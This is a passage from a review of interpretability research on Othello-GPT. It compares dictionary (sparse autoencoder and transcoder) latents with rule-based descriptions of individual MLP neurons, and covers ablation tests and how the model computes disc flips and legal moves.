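- They trained a linear probe on the latent activations and passed its weights through the autoencoder's decoder.
- They took the average latent activations on boards with the piece, subtracted the average on boards without it, and used the difference as the direction.

The second direction may barely test the dictionary. The decoder is linear, so decoding the difference between two average latent activations gives the difference between two average reconstructions. If the autoencoder reconstructs well, this is almost the same as the difference between the average original activations, which can be computed without a dictionary. Davis and colleagues did not try that simpler vector, so the second direction's failure could come from averaging rather than from the latents.

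The first direction had a different problem, which was that the probes on latents were already bad at reading the board. At best they matched a linear probe on layer 3 of the model, and in most layers they did worse than a probe given only the token and position embeddings. Davis and colleagues attribute this to unsupervised training, because its objective doesn't reward keeping pieces and squares apart. That could be right, but Karvonen and colleagues recovered most of the chess board from other autoencoders by using only precise latents, so the choice of dictionary and readout probably matters too. The main lesson for Othello is that a dictionary doesn't automatically supply good directions for editing. Zhang's edits did work, but they used latents picked by hand for their rules.

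### Describing neurons with rules instead

Researchers have also traced parts of Othello-GPT without a dictionary by studying individual MLP neurons, which already have fixed inputs and outputs. Some of these neurons follow simple rules, such as neuron 421 in layer 1 of the 8-by-8 model, which Lin and colleagues described in 2024. According to Singh and colleagues' summary, when A4 has just been played and B4 and C4 are occupied, this neuron moves the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". Lin and colleagues also found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect board patterns which make a move legal. According to Zhang, Lin and colleagues characterised the model's whole computation as a bag of heuristics.

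Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron, using the contents of all squares, the latest move and the flipped discs. Each tree tests at most four conditions in a row. They collected every path through the tree that ends in high activation. These paths form a list of alternatives, each a set of conditions that must all hold, such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". Given a pattern like this, their program returns the neurons whose rules it satisfies.

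They first tested the rules by replacing the well-described neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees. The model's predictions stayed accurate. Deleting the neurons or setting them to their average value made the predictions much worse, particularly in layers 5 and 6, so the trees preserve most of what these neurons contribute.

The other test is closer to Zhang's. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns of three squares that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off all neurons whose rules match one pattern. If the rules are right, the move's probability should fall when that pattern is the reason it's legal, and fall much less when only the other pattern is present. They measured both effects over 500 games. The results below leave out the 12 squares next to the centre, where the effects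 were less specific.

| | Matching pattern present | Only the other pattern present |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop in the move's probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% of positions | 7.9% |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own pattern, by a factor of two on average and about ten for the most extreme drops. But in nearly two thirds of positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the model must have other ways to compute that it is legal, as Singh and colleagues also conclude. The evidence is still much broader than Zhang's, because it covers every playable square and hundreds of games and includes a well-matched control.

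### Where the two accounts of flipping meet

Neuron 421 and L1M379 look like parts of the same kind of mechanism. Both are in the layer 1 MLP, respond to a recent move together with discs on a line, and apply only to particular squares. The neuron marks discs as "theirs" and the latent marks them as "mine", but both labels refer to the player who has just moved, described from different viewpoints.

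The latent's inputs include the colours of the three discs, whereas the neuron's rule only requires that B4 and C4 are occupied. If A4 was a legal move because of discs in another direction, B4 and C4 need not flip. The neuron would fire anyway and push the board representation the wrong way, and other parts of the model would have to correct it. He et al. raise the related possibility that attention heads inevitably copy outdated states from earlier moves and later latents compensate for them. They suggest that illegal predictions may occur when this compensation fails, but leave the idea to future work.

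*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a 2025 post by Jim Maar, gives a more complete set of rules for flips. Each rule specifies a square, a direction and a number $n$. It is true when $n$ "mine" discs lie in that direction before the first "theirs" disc, so that the opponent's move flips all $n$. The diagonal in the example from He and colleagues is the case $n = 1$. Singh and colleagues describe the flip circuits in this post as global and not rule-based, and therefore outside the scope of their method. However, the post does define flips by rules, which may be too long for their trees. Checking a line with several discs takes more than four questions, and one neuron may contribute to many lines.

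Nobody has yet connected the two levels. The ADC of a latent is a sum over neurons, so one could list the neurons through which L1M379 gets its activation and check whether they follow rules like that of neuron 421. Cao and colleagues built a set of positions that would suit a causal version of this test. They paired each of 1,000 moves that flip exactly one disc with another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc alone and is not on any line through it. At layer 5, the probe's evidence for who owns the disc differs between the two moves by an average of 14 logits, which is a very large gap. A latent that detects the flip should fire after the move that flips the disc but not after the other, and switching it off should shrink the gap.

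### Legal moves, and what dictionaries add

The accounts agree that the models compute legality late, in the last MLP of the 6-layer model and mainly in layers 5 and 6 of the 8-layer one. A neuron typically detects only some of the patterns that make a move legal, while a latent such as L5M733 apparently represents "B3 is legal" whatever the reason. One would expect this from a dictionary trained on the MLP's output, because neurons that detect different patterns for B3 all push the output in the direction that favours B3, and one latent can represent the sum.

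A dictionary can show what a group of neurons does together. It can also describe attention, which has no neurons, and He and colleagues used this to trace a flip back to the moves that caused it. Transcoders are easier to trace through because each latent compares a weighted sum of the MLP's input with a threshold, so one can split that sum over earlier latents without freezing any gates. However, this traces the transcoder's computation, which may reach the same predictions in a different way from the MLP it replaces.

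No published circuit uses dictionaries to connect square states to legal moves. He et al. traced flips, ownership and attention, but not L5M733. Zhang's edits in layer 4 show that latents for squares affect which moves the model predicts as legal, but they don't show which later latents carry the effect. Zhang considers complete tracing impossible for now, because it needs interpretable latents at every depth and the last layer has very few. The neurons in layers 5 and 6 currently show the final step, from square states to legal moves, more clearly.
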